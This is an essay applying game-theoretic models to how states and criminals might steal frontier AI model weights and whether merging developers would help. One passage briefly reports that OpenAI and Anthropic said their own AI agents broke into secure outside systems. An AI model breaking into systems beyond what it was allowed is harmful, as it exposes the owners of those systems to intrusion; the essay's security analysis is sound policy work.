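Varian (2004), *System Reliability and Free Riding*, models how much effort people make when their efforts combine in these ways. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by doing more than the least careful participant, so the others come down to that level. Suppose that each extra unit of effort removes the same share of the remaining risk, and that four holders would each choose to stop at a 5% chance of failure. A fifth, whose security costs eight times as much, would stop at 40%, so in Varian's model all five stop there. The best level for the group would be 12%, the average of the five figures, so the four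 strong holders would gain by helping the weak one.

Real holders would probably not let their defences slip that far. Brooks objects to Hirshleifer's example by pointing out that a nervous islander can build a wall around his own land on all sides. An AI developer's defences likewise protect its own product from being copied even if another developer is careless, so it has a reason to keep its risk of theft at 5% whatever the others do. But the public still faces the weak holder's 40% risk.

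Varian also finds that if all participants are alike, their number does not affect reliability in the weakest-link case. Under the formula, the risk of theft is far higher with five identical holders than with one. The results differ because Varian's system is tested once, at its weakest point, while the formula gives each holder a separate chance to fail. His result matches the table's row for fully shared risks, and the formula matches the row for independent risks.

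Even in Varian's model, more participants make a weakest-link system less reliable when they differ, because a larger group is more likely to include a careless member. If one in ten potential holders is careless, a group of five has a 41% chance of including at least one.

*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found that, as the theory predicts, people left the work to others least in weakest-link situations and most in best-shot ones. For AI, this suggests that a country should not rely on companies to volunteer the one well-protected backup that would survive a sabotage campaign, since each may assume that another will provide it.

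### Who holds frontier weights now

There is no public register of holders, so any count depends on how a holder is defined. A strict definition includes only organisations that have developed a model roughly as good as the best in the world and have not published its weights. In autumn 2026, three American organisations clearly meet it: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

A looser rule also includes developers whose closed models come close to the best, which adds Meta and Elon Musk's xAI in the United States. Alibaba and ByteDance in China keep some of their models closed, and Mistral in France offers both open and closed models, as CNews notes. Including these three is more doubtful, because there is little public evidence that their closed models are near the frontier.

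The strict rule gives three holders, the looser one five, and the loosest eight. If each holder had an independent 5% risk of theft per year, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 14.3%, 22.6% or 33.7%. The risks are unlikely to be equal, however. Thiergart thought that some frontier developers were far behind the rest on security, so the holders that only the looser rules admit may add more risk than they would if all risks were equal.

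All three counts are probably too low, because they leave out cloud companies and government customers that hold full copies of somebody else's model. These contracts are mostly private, and whether a cloud company can read the weights it hosts depends on the technical arrangements.

The number of holders that matters also depends on the thief. A criminal gang could steal from any holder. The Chinese government would have little need to steal from a Chinese company, which it could probably compel to cooperate, so for Chinese espionage only the holders outside China count.

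The count leaves out many of the strongest Chinese models because their developers, such as Moonshot, publish the weights. Anyone can copy a published model, so including Moonshot in the formula would put the risk at 100% whatever the other holders did. The formula is meant to measure how likely a thief is to get something better than the free models. Moonshot still counts during the weeks or months between finishing a new model and releasing it, if that model is better than anything already public.

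For the same reason, a closed model is no longer worth stealing once a competitor publishes a free one that matches it, even if the closed model's weights have stayed secret. How soon this happens depends on how far free models lag behind closed ones.

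## Whether a single leading developer attracts more state espionage

The calculations above assumed that every holder had a fixed risk of theft, however important it was. In reality, an intelligence service decides how many people and how much money to commit based on how much a model is worth and how well its owner guards it. A sole leader, meaning a developer clearly ahead of all others, may therefore face heavier attacks than any of several equal competitors would, and the heavier attacks could cancel out the benefit of its better defences.

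### The attacker's best choice

Economists model such struggles with a contest function, a formula that turns the spending of both sides into a probability. In the simplest version, which Gordon Tullock made popular in his work on lobbying, the chance of theft is the attacker's share of all the money spent. If the attacker spends A and the defender spends D, the chance is

A/(A + D)

An attacker who matches the defender's spending succeeds half the time, and one who spends a third as much succeeds a quarter of the time.

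Let V be the value of the stolen model to the attacker. The average gain from spending A is then

V × A/(A + D) − A

The first dollars raise the chance of theft a lot, and later ones raise it less. The attacker does best to stop where one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to the expected prize. By calculus, one more dollar adds VD/(A + D)², so at the stopping point (A + D)² = VD, and the best attack is

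A = √(VD) − D

Putting this into the first formula gives the chance of theft that the defender should expect:

1 − √(D/V)

If D is as large as V or larger, the attacker does best to stay away.

If a model is worth $4 billion to a foreign state and has $1 billion of defences around it, the state does best to spend $1 billion trying to steal it, which gives it a 50% chance of success. If the model's value doubles to $8 billion and the defences stay the same, the state spends $1.83 billion and has a 65% chance. If the defences double too, the state spends $2 billion and its chance returns to 50%.

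The result depends only on the ratio of D to V. A merger must therefore raise V by a larger factor than D for the merged developer to be more likely to lose its model than any one of its predecessors was. In the earlier example, five developers together spent $6 billion a year on security, and after a merger the same level of protection cost $2 billion. If the merged developer spends only $2 billion, D stays the same and any rise in V makes theft more likely. If it keeps spending $6 billion and protection grows in proportion to spending, D triples, so theft becomes more likely only if V more than triples.

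Under the formula, making theft unlikely is also expensive. The defender has to spend 81% of the model's value to the attacker to cut the chance of theft to 10%, and 90% to cut it to 5%. If a state valued a model at $100 billion, the model's owner would have to spend $90 billion to reach 5%.

Better defences can lead an attacker to spend more even as they make theft less likely. The attacker's optimal spending rises with D until D reaches a quarter of V, where the chance of theft is 50%. Beyond that point, optimal spending falls. A rise in attempted break-ins after a developer improves its security therefore does not show that the improvement failed.

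### What the formula leaves out

There is a limit to how much a state can usefully spend on one theft, because few people have the skills for the hardest operations and every extra agent or intrusion makes discovery more likely. The budget that RAND assigned to the strongest attackers, up to $1 billion and 1,000 specialists, gives a rough idea of what that limit might be. The table compares the formula with and without a $1 billion limit.

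| Value of the model to the state | Defence | Best attack without a ceiling | Chance of theft without a ceiling | Chance of theft with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 50% | 50% |
| $8 billion | $1 billion | $1.83 billion | 65% | 50% |
| $8 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | 50% | 33% |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion | 90% | 50% |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | $17.4 billion | 78% | 17% |

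Once the state has reached the ceiling, a more valuable model attracts no further effort, and every extra dollar of defence lowers the risk. A developer could then cut the chance of theft to 5% by spending $19 billion on defences, however much the state wanted the model, which is of the same order as Nevo's estimate of tens of billions of dollars for secure data centres. The comparison is loose because it assumes that a dollar of defence offsets a dollar of attack, which nobody has measured.

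Alper notes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported that their own AI agents broke into secure outside systems. If agents can do the work of scarce specialists, a state could turn much more money into skilled attacks than RAND assumed in 2024.

States also start with tools and access from earlier operations. Suppose a state's existing tools and access are equivalent to $1.5 billion of attack spending, and a developer has $1 billion of defences. The state has a 60% chance of stealing the model without spending more, and extra spending isn't worthwhile unless the model is worth more than $6.25 billion to it. Below that value, the state would not increase its spending as the developer became more important.

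Fixed costs work the other way. A state that steals from an American company risks sanctions, expulsions or retaliation, and these do not shrink if the operation is small. At its best level of spending, the attacker's average profit is (√V − √D)². That is $1 billion for a model worth $4 billion (V) behind $1 billion of defences (D), and $2 billion if two such developers merge and both figures double. A state that put the cost of retaliation at $1.5 billion would attack the merged developer but not a smaller one. This effect does not appear in the simple formula, because the merger raised V and D by the same factor.

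Finally, the attacker's chance of success changes smoothly with spending in the formula, while RAND's security levels work more like steps. Squaring A and D makes the formula more step-like. An attacker who spends half as much as the defender then succeeds 20% of the time instead of 33%, so a developer that can outspend its attacker gains more from doing so.

### Forethought's argument

The premises of the best-known analysis of the question, a 2024 Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, fit this formula well, though the note has no formula of its own. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single Western project to have a larger D and a larger V, and they worry that attacks would come sooner.

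The larger D would come from pooled money and government protection, but they also give reasons to doubt this premise. The government could provide strong security to several companies or require it of them, and companies might well meet a strict standard because so much money is at stake. Research could also make strong security cheaper. In each case, the separate developers' D would catch up with the merged developer's, so a merger would add less.

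According to the note, V grows mainly because of the race between the United States and China. A merger might speed up American progress by pooling chips, which would give China more to gain from stealing the result. China might also merge its own projects in response. The note gives no estimate of how much V would grow, and the formula cannot settle the matter without one.

Earlier attacks would matter because defences take years to build. Suppose a merged project spends $1 billion on defence in its first year, $3 billion in its second and $5 billion in its third, and its model is worth $8 billion to a foreign state throughout. By the formula, the chance of theft is 65% in the first year, 39% in the second and 21% in the third. A state that attacked from the start would have an 83% chance of at least one success, compared with 21% for a state that began in the third year. An early model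 is probably worth less than a later one, so these figures are probably too pessimistic, but a foothold from the first year might still be useful in the third.

Because the merged project is both harder to steal from and a more attractive target, Hadshar and Davidson infer that a merger would do more to keep models from weaker thieves than from China. Better security reduces the number of groups able to steal the weights, but China is among the most capable of them, and the race would increase its motive more than anyone else's. The table tests this inference for a merger that raises the defence from $1 billion to $4 billion, and raises the model's value to the state that can spend without limit from $16 billion to $64 billion.

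| Thief | Chance before the merger | Chance after the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal gang with at most $1 million | 0.1% | 0.025% |
| State without a ceiling, for which the prize quadruples | 75% | 75% |
| State with a ceiling of $1 billion | 50% | 20% |

The inference holds against a state without a ceiling, because the merger cuts the gang's chance by three quarters and leaves the state's unchanged. If the state has a ceiling, the gang's chance still falls by a larger share, but the state's falls by 30 percentage points, which is far more than the gang's entire chance before the merger. Even 100 such gangs attacking independently would together have only about a 9.5% chance before the merger and 2.5% after it. Someone who believes that China already spends as much as it usefully can should therefore expect the merger to help most against China.

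The figures for the gang are probably too low for today's developers, since Thiergart thought that most of them did not yet meet the standard meant to stop criminal gangs. If so, a merger could prevent more thefts by gangs than the table shows, though a developer could also reach that standard without merging.

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that several projects could have good enough security to stop both kinds of thief, and that a merger would be bad on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power. They call the note rough, say they are not security experts, and list security among the main ways they could be wrong.

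### Replies to Forethought

Readers published several replies to the note. Citing the weakest-link argument, some readers doubted that a government could protect many projects as well as one. They added that every additional project means more people who might leak information.

Another reader objected to comparing one project with several at the same date. If a merger speeds up progress, the single project will have a better model by that date than the separate projects would have had, so its weights will be more valuable to steal. The reader proposed comparing projects at the same level of ability instead. Part of the rise in V then disappears, because a model that can automate research is a valuable target whether one company has it or five do. But the merged project reaches the dangerous level earlier, with less time to build its defences, which is the same problem as an earlier attack.

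A third reply argued that centralisation would slow progress, as its author thought had happened in fusion research, though others disputed that history. If centralisation does slow progress, a merged project might have a less valuable model than Forethought assumed, and a foreign rival might catch up without stealing anything.

One commenter suggested that governments could take close control of AI companies without merging them. Governments could then raise every developer's D by requiring security measures, without changing the part of V that depends on there being a sole leader. This is close to what Hadshar and Davidson prefer, though a state trying to steal a model would still have several targets to choose from.

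### Aschenbrenner's case for one locked-down project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the opposite conclusion in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), published six months before Forethought's note. He argued that AI companies had weak security and that no private company could withstand a determined state by itself. He predicted that by about 2027 or 2028 the American government would run some kind of AGI project, with its core researchers working in secure facilities, as the Manhattan Project's scientists did. Spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, however, so the comparison calls for caution.

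Aschenbrenner expected China, once it understood what was at stake, to commit thousands of people and billions of dollars to stealing American AI work. In terms of the formula, he assumed V was so large that China would attack as hard as it could, however many companies there were. If he is right, a merger cannot make the attacks much worse, and the only remaining question is how to make D as large as possible.

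The disagreement with Forethought therefore depends on two questions of fact. The first is whether a state would hold back against several developers and attack harder once there was only one. The second is whether a government could protect several companies as well as a single project. Aschenbrenner's argument works only if the answer to the second is no, because otherwise security is no reason to merge the companies.

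### What the known cases show

States almost certainly want American AI technology. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). It is much harder to find out whether attackers single out the leading developer.

The clearest court case concerns Linwei Ding, a former software engineer at Google. According to Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine*, Ding, who had ties to technology companies in China, stole 2,000 pages of confidential documents about Google's AI and supercomputing infrastructure and uploaded them to a cloud account. A San Francisco court convicted him of stealing trade secrets in 2026, and he received a sentence of just under a year. The documents did not include model weights.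 Because Ding stole from the company where he already worked, the case is not evidence of how a state picks its targets.

The OpenAI case is more recent and less clear. On 30 September 2026, a team that searches the company's San Francisco offices for surveillance equipment found a recording device in a conference room, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October. A grand jury later indicted him for illegally intercepting conversations, according to World Journal's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴*, and he has pleaded not guilty.

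Prosecutors first alleged that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia (The Straits Times, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*). A later filing mentioned contact with several people affiliated with the Saudi government (Engadget, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). But prosecutors then told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government. The judge ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" at that point (The Times of Israel, *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*). At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's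 computer. The trial is due to begin on 20 January.

Even if a state was behind the device, it spent very little on it. OpenAI described the device as having advanced encryption and being built to evade detection. But Dellinger (2026), in *Man Accused of Bugging OpenAI Said Elon Musk Was His Role Model*, cites a Bloomberg report that it was a $14 hobbyist product, and adds that Alfozan had allegedly asked a chatbot how to improve it. The device also threatened secrets spoken aloud rather than weights. OpenAI says it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data.

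The case is more useful as evidence about defence. RAND's list of SL3 measures includes routine sweeps for hidden devices, and a routine sweep found this device about two days after prosecutors think Alfozan planted it. But Engadget reports that investigators also found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September. If the allegation is true, someone had been recording inside the company for weeks before the sweep.

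Other campaigns have aimed at several developers at once. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), American agencies say that six Chinese AI companies used large-scale distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, against four developers' models (Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok). This is weak evidence about espionage, because companies ran these campaigns and querying a fourth model takes little more effort than querying three.

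Chinese intelligence also appears to direct some of its effort at targets other than the leading developers. NDTV Profit's *Chinese Hackers Posed As US AI Experts To Target Policy Researchers* describes a campaign that the security company Proofpoint attributed to a Chinese hacking group. Posing as well-known experts, the hackers wrote to fewer than ten people, including specialists in AI regulation and export controls, and tried to steal their passwords. Proofpoint thought the hackers wanted information about American policy more than about technology. The Chinese government regularly denies conducting cyber-espionage.

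On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which now owns Grok. Alper reports that Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access the companies' model weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI by stealing one advanced model. The companies did not immediately comment.

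Alper writes that there are few known cases of weight theft but many reports of distillation. None of the incidents described here was a confirmed theft of weights.

### Rising effort or a ceiling already reached

If a state spies harder on higher-ranked developers, the leader should face more attempts than the runners-up, and the attacks should shift when another company takes the lead. If the state is already spying as hard as it can, all the leading developers should face similar attacks, with little change when the leader changes. The cases so far involve Google, OpenAI and several others, which looks more like the second pattern. But the same cases would appear under the first, because no developer in 2026 is so far ahead that a spy could ignore the others.

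The low cost of the known operations suggests that states have not reached a ceiling. A single engineer with a cloud account and a $14 recorder are far less than 1,000 specialists and $1 billion. This evidence is also weak, because most major state operations probably stay secret and the cases that reach the courts are likely to be the clumsy ones. Mint reports that poor tradecraft has led to scores of arrests of Chinese agents.

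China, at least, could increase its espionage. Mint cites a European intelligence agency's estimate that about 600,000 people work on intelligence and security for the Chinese state, and a 2023 FBI assessment that Chinese-backed hackers outnumber the FBI's own cyber staff by at least 50 to 1. Most of these people have other work, and few could take part in the most difficult operations. Still, a state accused of stealing even genetically modified corn seed could move people to AI if it considered the models valuable enough. A shortage of top specialists is more likely to limit it than a shortage of staff.

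A ceiling on a state's spending rules out a heavier attack on a merged developer only if the state had reached the ceiling before the merger. Suppose a state spends $100 million against each of five developers, and each has defences of $1 billion. By the formula, each faces a 9% risk of theft. If the five merge, the state might raise its spending to the ceiling of $1 billion. With defences of $4 billion, the merged developer would face a 20% risk, more than double what each had faced before. If the five risks were independent, however, the chance of at least one theft before the merger was 38%, so the merger would still have made theft less likely. If the merged developer had kept its defences at $1 billion, its risk would have been 50%, and the merger would have made theft more likely.

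Khanna's request could help replace these invented figures with real ones. If the companies reported when each attempt happened and how sophisticated it was, investigators could check whether attacks on a developer increased after it released the strongest model of the time. But the companies may not have noticed every attempt, and they have a commercial reason not to disclose the ones they did.

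## How to divide limited defences among several targets

A spy service can target whichever holder of a frontier model offers the most for the effort. A government trying to stop it has a limited number of skilled people, so sending a team to one developer leaves fewer for the others. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, economists and political scientists studied this problem in the case of terrorists attacking cities. Much of their theory also applies to thieves and AI developers.

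### Lowering the thief's best option

*Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) models a defender who divides scarce resources among several sites before an attacker chooses where to strike. In its simplest case, protecting one site does nothing to protect the others. The attacker strikes the site with the highest expected gain, so the defender should reduce that maximum as far as the resources allow.

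Suppose three developers have models worth 10, 6 and 4 to a thief, and the government has 0.8 of protection to divide among them. A developer that receives protection r faces a 1 − r chance of theft. Without protection, the thief would take the most valuable model and gain 10.

The government starts with the best model, because protecting either of the others would not change the thief's choice. At r = 0.4, the thief has a 60% chance of stealing it and expects to gain 6, the same as from the unprotected second model. From then on the government has to protect both, since lowering the gain from only one would send the thief to the other. Lowering the thief's gain by another 1 takes 1/10 for the best model and 1/6 for the second, or 0.267 together. The remaining 0.4 is therefore enough to lower the thief's best gain by 1.5, to 4.5.

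The three developers get r = 0.55, 0.25 and 0. The developer with the weakest model gets nothing because the thief would gain only 4 there even if the theft were certain to succeed. It would get some protection if the budget rose above about 0.93. Other ways of dividing the 0.8 leave the thief better off.

| Division of the protection | Gain from the model worth 10 | Gain from the model worth 6 | Gain from the model worth 4 | Thief's best gain |
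|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (0.27 each) | 7.3 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 7.3 |
| In proportion to value (0.4, 0.24, 0.16) | 6 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 6 |
| Everything on the best model | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Powell's rule (0.55, 0.25, 0) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 4.5 |

If the government had a single project to protect and gave it the whole 0.8, a thief would expect to gain only 2 from a model worth 10. The model would have to be worth 22.5 before the thief's expected gain returned to 4.5.

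Powell's working paper *Defending Against Strategic Terrorists Over the Long Run* (2006) criticised the US Department of Homeland Security for allocating money by risk without fully accounting for how terrorists would adjust in response. Officials protecting AI models could make the same mistake. If they saw that every known attack had targeted the leading developer and put all 0.8 there, the thief would switch to the second developer and gain 6.

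A thief's gain and a country's loss can differ. China might gain little from stealing a model it could nearly match, for example, while a terrorist group's theft of the same model would be a disaster. In *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (2009), Powell showed that the defender should still reduce what the attacker can expect to gain from its best target, even if the sites the attacker values most are not the ones whose loss would harm the defender most. When two sites offer the attacker the same gain, it strikes the one whose loss would harm the defender less. If it favoured the more harmful target, the defender could move a tiny amount of protection there and make the other site more attractive.

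Powell's 2007 article also covers spending that protects every site at once, such as border defence and intelligence. In the example, moving 0.1 out of the developers' own protection raises the thief's best gain from 4.5 to 4.875. Spending that 0.1 on counterintelligence for all three would be worthwhile if it stopped more than about 8% of attempts, whichever developer the thief targeted.

Another of his cases combines deliberate attacks with chance events, such as a disease that terrorists might spread but that also breaks out naturally. For model weights, the equivalent chance event is an engineer uploading the files to the wrong place by mistake. When one developer becomes more careful, a less protected developer does not make more mistakes as a result, so a country gets the full benefit of preventing them.

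### Five developers against one project

A state can also divide its effort among several developers at the same time. Suppose it spends 1 in total, each of five developers spends 1 on defence, and the chance of theft from a developer is the attacker's share of the spending there, as in the simple contest function. If the state spends everything on one developer, its chance is 50%. If it spends 0.2 on each, it has a one-in-six chance at every developer and a 60% chance of stealing from at least one. Spreading out works better because the first dollars spent attacking each developer raise the chance of theft the most.

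If the five merge and the project spends all 5 on defence, the same attack succeeds 17% of the time. To get back to 60%, the state would have to spend more than seven times as much, or 7.4. In the earlier example, where a state spends $100 million on each of five developers and can usefully spend at most $1 billion on one, it could only double its total spending.

The merged project has this large advantage only if it keeps all five developers' budgets. If it spends 1, as each developer did before, the chance of theft is 50%, and the state can cancel the remaining advantage by increasing its attack by about half. If the project spends less than 0.67, the merger makes theft more likely even if the attack does not grow.

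The number of developers therefore matters a great deal when they share one pool of defences, but very little when each has its own. The table gives the chance of at least one theft when a total attack of 1 is spread evenly across the developers.

| Number of developers | Each spends 1 on defence | All share a total defence of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 17% |
| 2 | 56% | 31% |
| 5 | 60% | 60% |
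| 10 | 61% | 84% |

Company money fits the middle column better, because each new developer has its own revenue and investors. The supply of experts with experience of state attackers is closer to fixed, and so is the attention of intelligence agencies, at least for some years. The case for a single project is therefore stronger if people are the bottleneck than if money is.

The advantage of a merger also depends on the shape of the contest. In the more step-like version of the formula, which squares both sides' spending, the state does best to attack a single developer and succeeds half the time. Against the merged project with all 5, it would succeed less than 4% of the time, and it would have to spend five times as much to return to 50%.

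### A defender who has to hold every front

These examples fix what both sides spend. In *Asymmetric Conflict*, Clark and Konrad (2007) let each side choose how much to spend in a weakest-link problem, with the simple contest function at each front. They found that the defender is at a considerable disadvantage. With many fronts, its expected payoff falls to zero even if it has an advantage at each one, and it sometimes surrenders without a fight.

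*The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2010) shows that the defender always fights exactly when holding all n fronts is worth at least n − 1 times as much to it as one success is worth to the attacker. With five developers, secrecy has to be worth at least four times the thief's prize, and with ten, nine times.

Suppose a thief values a frontier model at $4 billion, and a government values keeping all such models secret at $16 billion. With one project to protect, the government spends $2.56 billion, the thief spends $0.64 billion, and the chance of theft is 20%. With five equal developers, the government spends about $1.05 billion on each and the thief $0.26 billion on each. The chance of theft at each developer is still 20%, but the chance of at least one theft is 67%. The government's total spending doubles to $5.24 billion, which equals the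 entire benefit it expects from defending the models. With a sixth developer, the government would give up on defence 20% of the time.

One merged project would be as risky as the five developers only if its model were worth about $33 billion to the thief, assuming secrecy was still worth $16 billion to the government. Forethought worries that a merger raises the prize, but here the prize would have to rise more than eightfold to make the merged project as risky. The calculation does not require the merged project to inherit the five developers' budgets, because the defender chooses its spending again after the merger.

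In AI policy, surrender would probably mean that a government stopped trying to keep model weights secret and relied on staying ahead instead. This resembles the view of the people Brundage calls "security doomers".

Kovenock and colleagues tested the theory on 96 students at Purdue University, who played attackers and defenders of four targets. A defender received 200 in experimental money for holding all four, and an attacker received 40 or 80 for taking at least one. When the attacker's prize is 40, the theory predicts that the attacker takes at least one target about half the time, even though the defender's prize is five times as large.

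In theory, attackers should have spread their resources evenly over all the targets, but the students did so less than 30% of the time and attacked only one target almost 45% of the time. When the researchers changed the rule so that whoever spent more on a target always won it, attackers attacked at most one target in over 80% of rounds, as the theory for that rule predicts. Both sides also spent more than was optimal in theory. Students playing for small sums are a poor stand-in for an intelligence service, but the result suggests that real attackers may concentrate more than the simple formula implies. In the example of five developers, greater concentration would lower the chance of theft only from 60% to 50%.

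### An attacker whose aims nobody knows

Powell's basic example and Clark and Konrad's model assume that the defender knows what the attacker wants. But a government may not know whether a foreign service wants the best general model, the best model for cyberattacks, or whichever model its engineers could most easily run. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) analyses a defender who can only assign probabilities to the attacker's possible preferences. In this model, the attacker sees the defences and then makes one attack.

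The defender may do best to leave a location unguarded, even without knowing the attacker's aims. Summarising her work, Bier (2005) applied this to American security grants, quoting a critic who thought it made no sense to neglect New York and Los Angeles to keep Wyoming safe. An AI policy that gave every holder an equal share of government help would have the same fault if some held models that hardly anyone wanted to steal.

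A location can even be too secure. Suppose a country would lose 10 if a thief stole developer A's model and 4 if the thief stole B's. A's defences fail half the time and cannot improve, while B's fail only 5% of the time. The thief is equally likely to value the two models the same or to value B's four times as much. With these defences, either kind of thief attacks A, and the country expects to lose 5. If B relaxed its defences so that they failed 15% of the time, a thief who favoured B's model would attack B instead, and the expected loss would fall to 2.8.

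No regulator is likely to ask a developer to weaken its security, and doing so works only if the thief makes a single attempt. A decoy, such as a fake set of weights behind weaker defences, could draw thieves away at less risk. But the example shows that further protecting an already well-protected developer can do harm if a less secure developer with a more dangerous model cannot keep up.

Bier and colleagues also found that as the number of locations grows, the defender can reduce the risk at a reasonable cost only if the number of valuable ones stays limited. This is fairly encouraging for protecting weights, because few organisations hold closed frontier models, whereas a country has thousands of bridges and stadiums. It would be less encouraging if every large cloud customer had a full copy of the weights.

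The right defence also depends on what else the attacker could do. Bier and colleagues found that as the attacker's alternative improves, the best amount to spend on defending a location can first rise and then fall, or the reverse. This is probably because an attacker with no good alternative will attack somewhere regardless of the defences, while one with an excellent alternative will stay away even if there are none. Defences can deter best when the alternative is between these extremes. For a state that wants a frontier model, the alternatives to theft include training its own and using a free one.

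Bier and colleagues concluded that the defender prefers to make its defences public, because attackers can avoid a strong site only if they know it is strong. Powell's *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007) examines the case where only the defender knows which sites are weak. Spending more on a weak site then protects it but may also reveal that it is weak. An AI developer with strong security therefore has more to gain from publishing its security level than one with serious flaws, and if the strong developers publish, attackers may suspect that those who don't are weak.

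Bier and colleagues do not account for how hard the attacker tries. Hausken's later paper, also titled *Choosing what to protect*, makes the chance of success at each target depend on the resources of both sides. The advice to leave some targets unguarded is weaker in such a contest because, under the simple formula for it, even the smallest attack on an undefended developer succeeds. A little protection for the least important developer is therefore usually worth its cost.

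### Developers who decide for themselves

Each AI company chooses its own security, and no one divides a shared budget among them. Bier and colleagues found that a single decision-maker does better than separate ones, because each separate defender ignores the attacks that its defences divert to others.

Suppose two developers have equally good models, and a thief who attacks either one has a 20% chance of success. The thief makes one attempt and picks at random, so each developer has a 10% risk. One developer then pays to cut the thief's chance to 15%, and the thief attacks the other instead. The first developer's risk falls from 10% to zero, the second's doubles to 20%, and the chance that the thief gets a model stays at 20%. The public gains only if the second developer makes the same improvement, which cuts the chance of theft to 15%.

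Economists who study terrorism have found shifts like this. After airports installed metal detectors, for example, terrorists turned from hijackings to kidnappings. In AI, the developers with weaker security would be the obvious targets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal gangs and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

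Separate developers may spend more on defence than a common owner would, because each gains by being harder to steal from than its rivals. The extra spending is wasteful for the companies as a group, but it may benefit the public if they would otherwise spend too little. Merging them into a single developer removes this motive, because there is no longer a rival to divert thieves to.

Shared risks can have the opposite effect and make companies spend too little. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal's *Interdependent Security* (2003) gives the example of an airline that screens its own passengers' bags carefully but also loads bags transferred from other airlines. A bomb can still reach its planes through a careless partner, so the airline gets less protection for the money it spends on screening.

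Suppose two AI developers share a contractor or a software system. Without a strong security programme, each has a 20% chance of losing its weights to a direct attack and a 10% chance of losing them through an attack that starts at an unprotected partner. A theft costs a developer $1 billion, and a second theft adds no further loss. The programme costs $190 million and stops only direct attacks.

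If the partner has the programme, buying it saves an expected $200 million, which is more than its $190 million cost. If the partner does not, buying it saves only $180 million, because the weights would sometimes leak through the partner anyway. So if neither developer has the programme, neither has a reason to buy it alone. Each then expects to lose $280 million a year, although both would be safe if each paid the $190 million. With four unprotected partners instead of one, the programme would save only $131 million.

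A merger would solve this problem, because a single owner would count the damage that one part does to another. So would a rule that made both developers buy the programme, or a promise by one to buy it that persuaded the other to do the same. The largest developer may be able to start a chain of such purchases by itself, since its good security makes security more worthwhile for everyone connected to it.

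In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb calculated how much a single firm should spend on extra security to minimise the sum of that spending and its expected loss. For the two broad families of formulas they examined, this amount is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. A developer with a 40% chance of theft and $5 billion at stake has an expected loss of $2 billion, so it should spend at most about $740 million on extra security.

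The developer would often spend less. If z is its extra spending in billions and the chance of theft is 40%/(1 + z), which belongs to one of their families of functions, the best choice for the developer is to spend $410 million and accept a 28% chance of theft. If a theft would also do $45 billion of damage to everybody else, the best spending with that damage included is $3.47 billion, which lowers the chance to 9%. A developer that considers only its own interest would spend about an eighth of that.

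Some of that damage could come from misuse. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief could strip out the safeguards built into the weights and spread an unrestricted version widely.

A thief who responds to the defences makes the problem worse. By the earlier formula, the best attack on a model worth V behind defences of D succeeds with probability 1 − √(D/V). If the developer would lose L from a theft, it does best to spend L²/(4V), and the chance of theft is then

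1 − L/(2V)

A developer that would lose as much as the thief would gain therefore spends a quarter of the model's value on defence and loses the model half the time. It would choose a 10% risk only if it stood to lose 1.8 times as much as the thief gained. A government that wanted a 10% risk could raise L by making the developer pay for damage to others, or it could set the level of defence by law. A merger would not have this effect, because the merged company would still not bear the harm to the public.

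### How well the models fit AI weights

Recent game-theoretic work on AI security mostly deals with other questions. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), an AI laboratory decides how to release a model that both attackers and defenders will use to find software flaws, and the two sides then play against each other. The laboratory is a player, but the game concerns release, not theft. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) cites Gordon and Loeb alongside work on jailbreaks and prompt injection, which are ways of tricking a running model rather than copying it. (In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a plan and the other responds.)

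*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an attacker and a defender who each choose how much AI to use. The attacker's AI erodes the protection that the defender's AI provides. When the defender invests more, there is more protection to erode, so the attacker has a stronger reason to invest too. In an older model, *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, extra defence can raise or lower an attacker's effort, as it can under the simple contest function. A merged developer's larger security budget might therefore cause some of the heavier attack on its weights that Forethought attributes to its model being more valuable.

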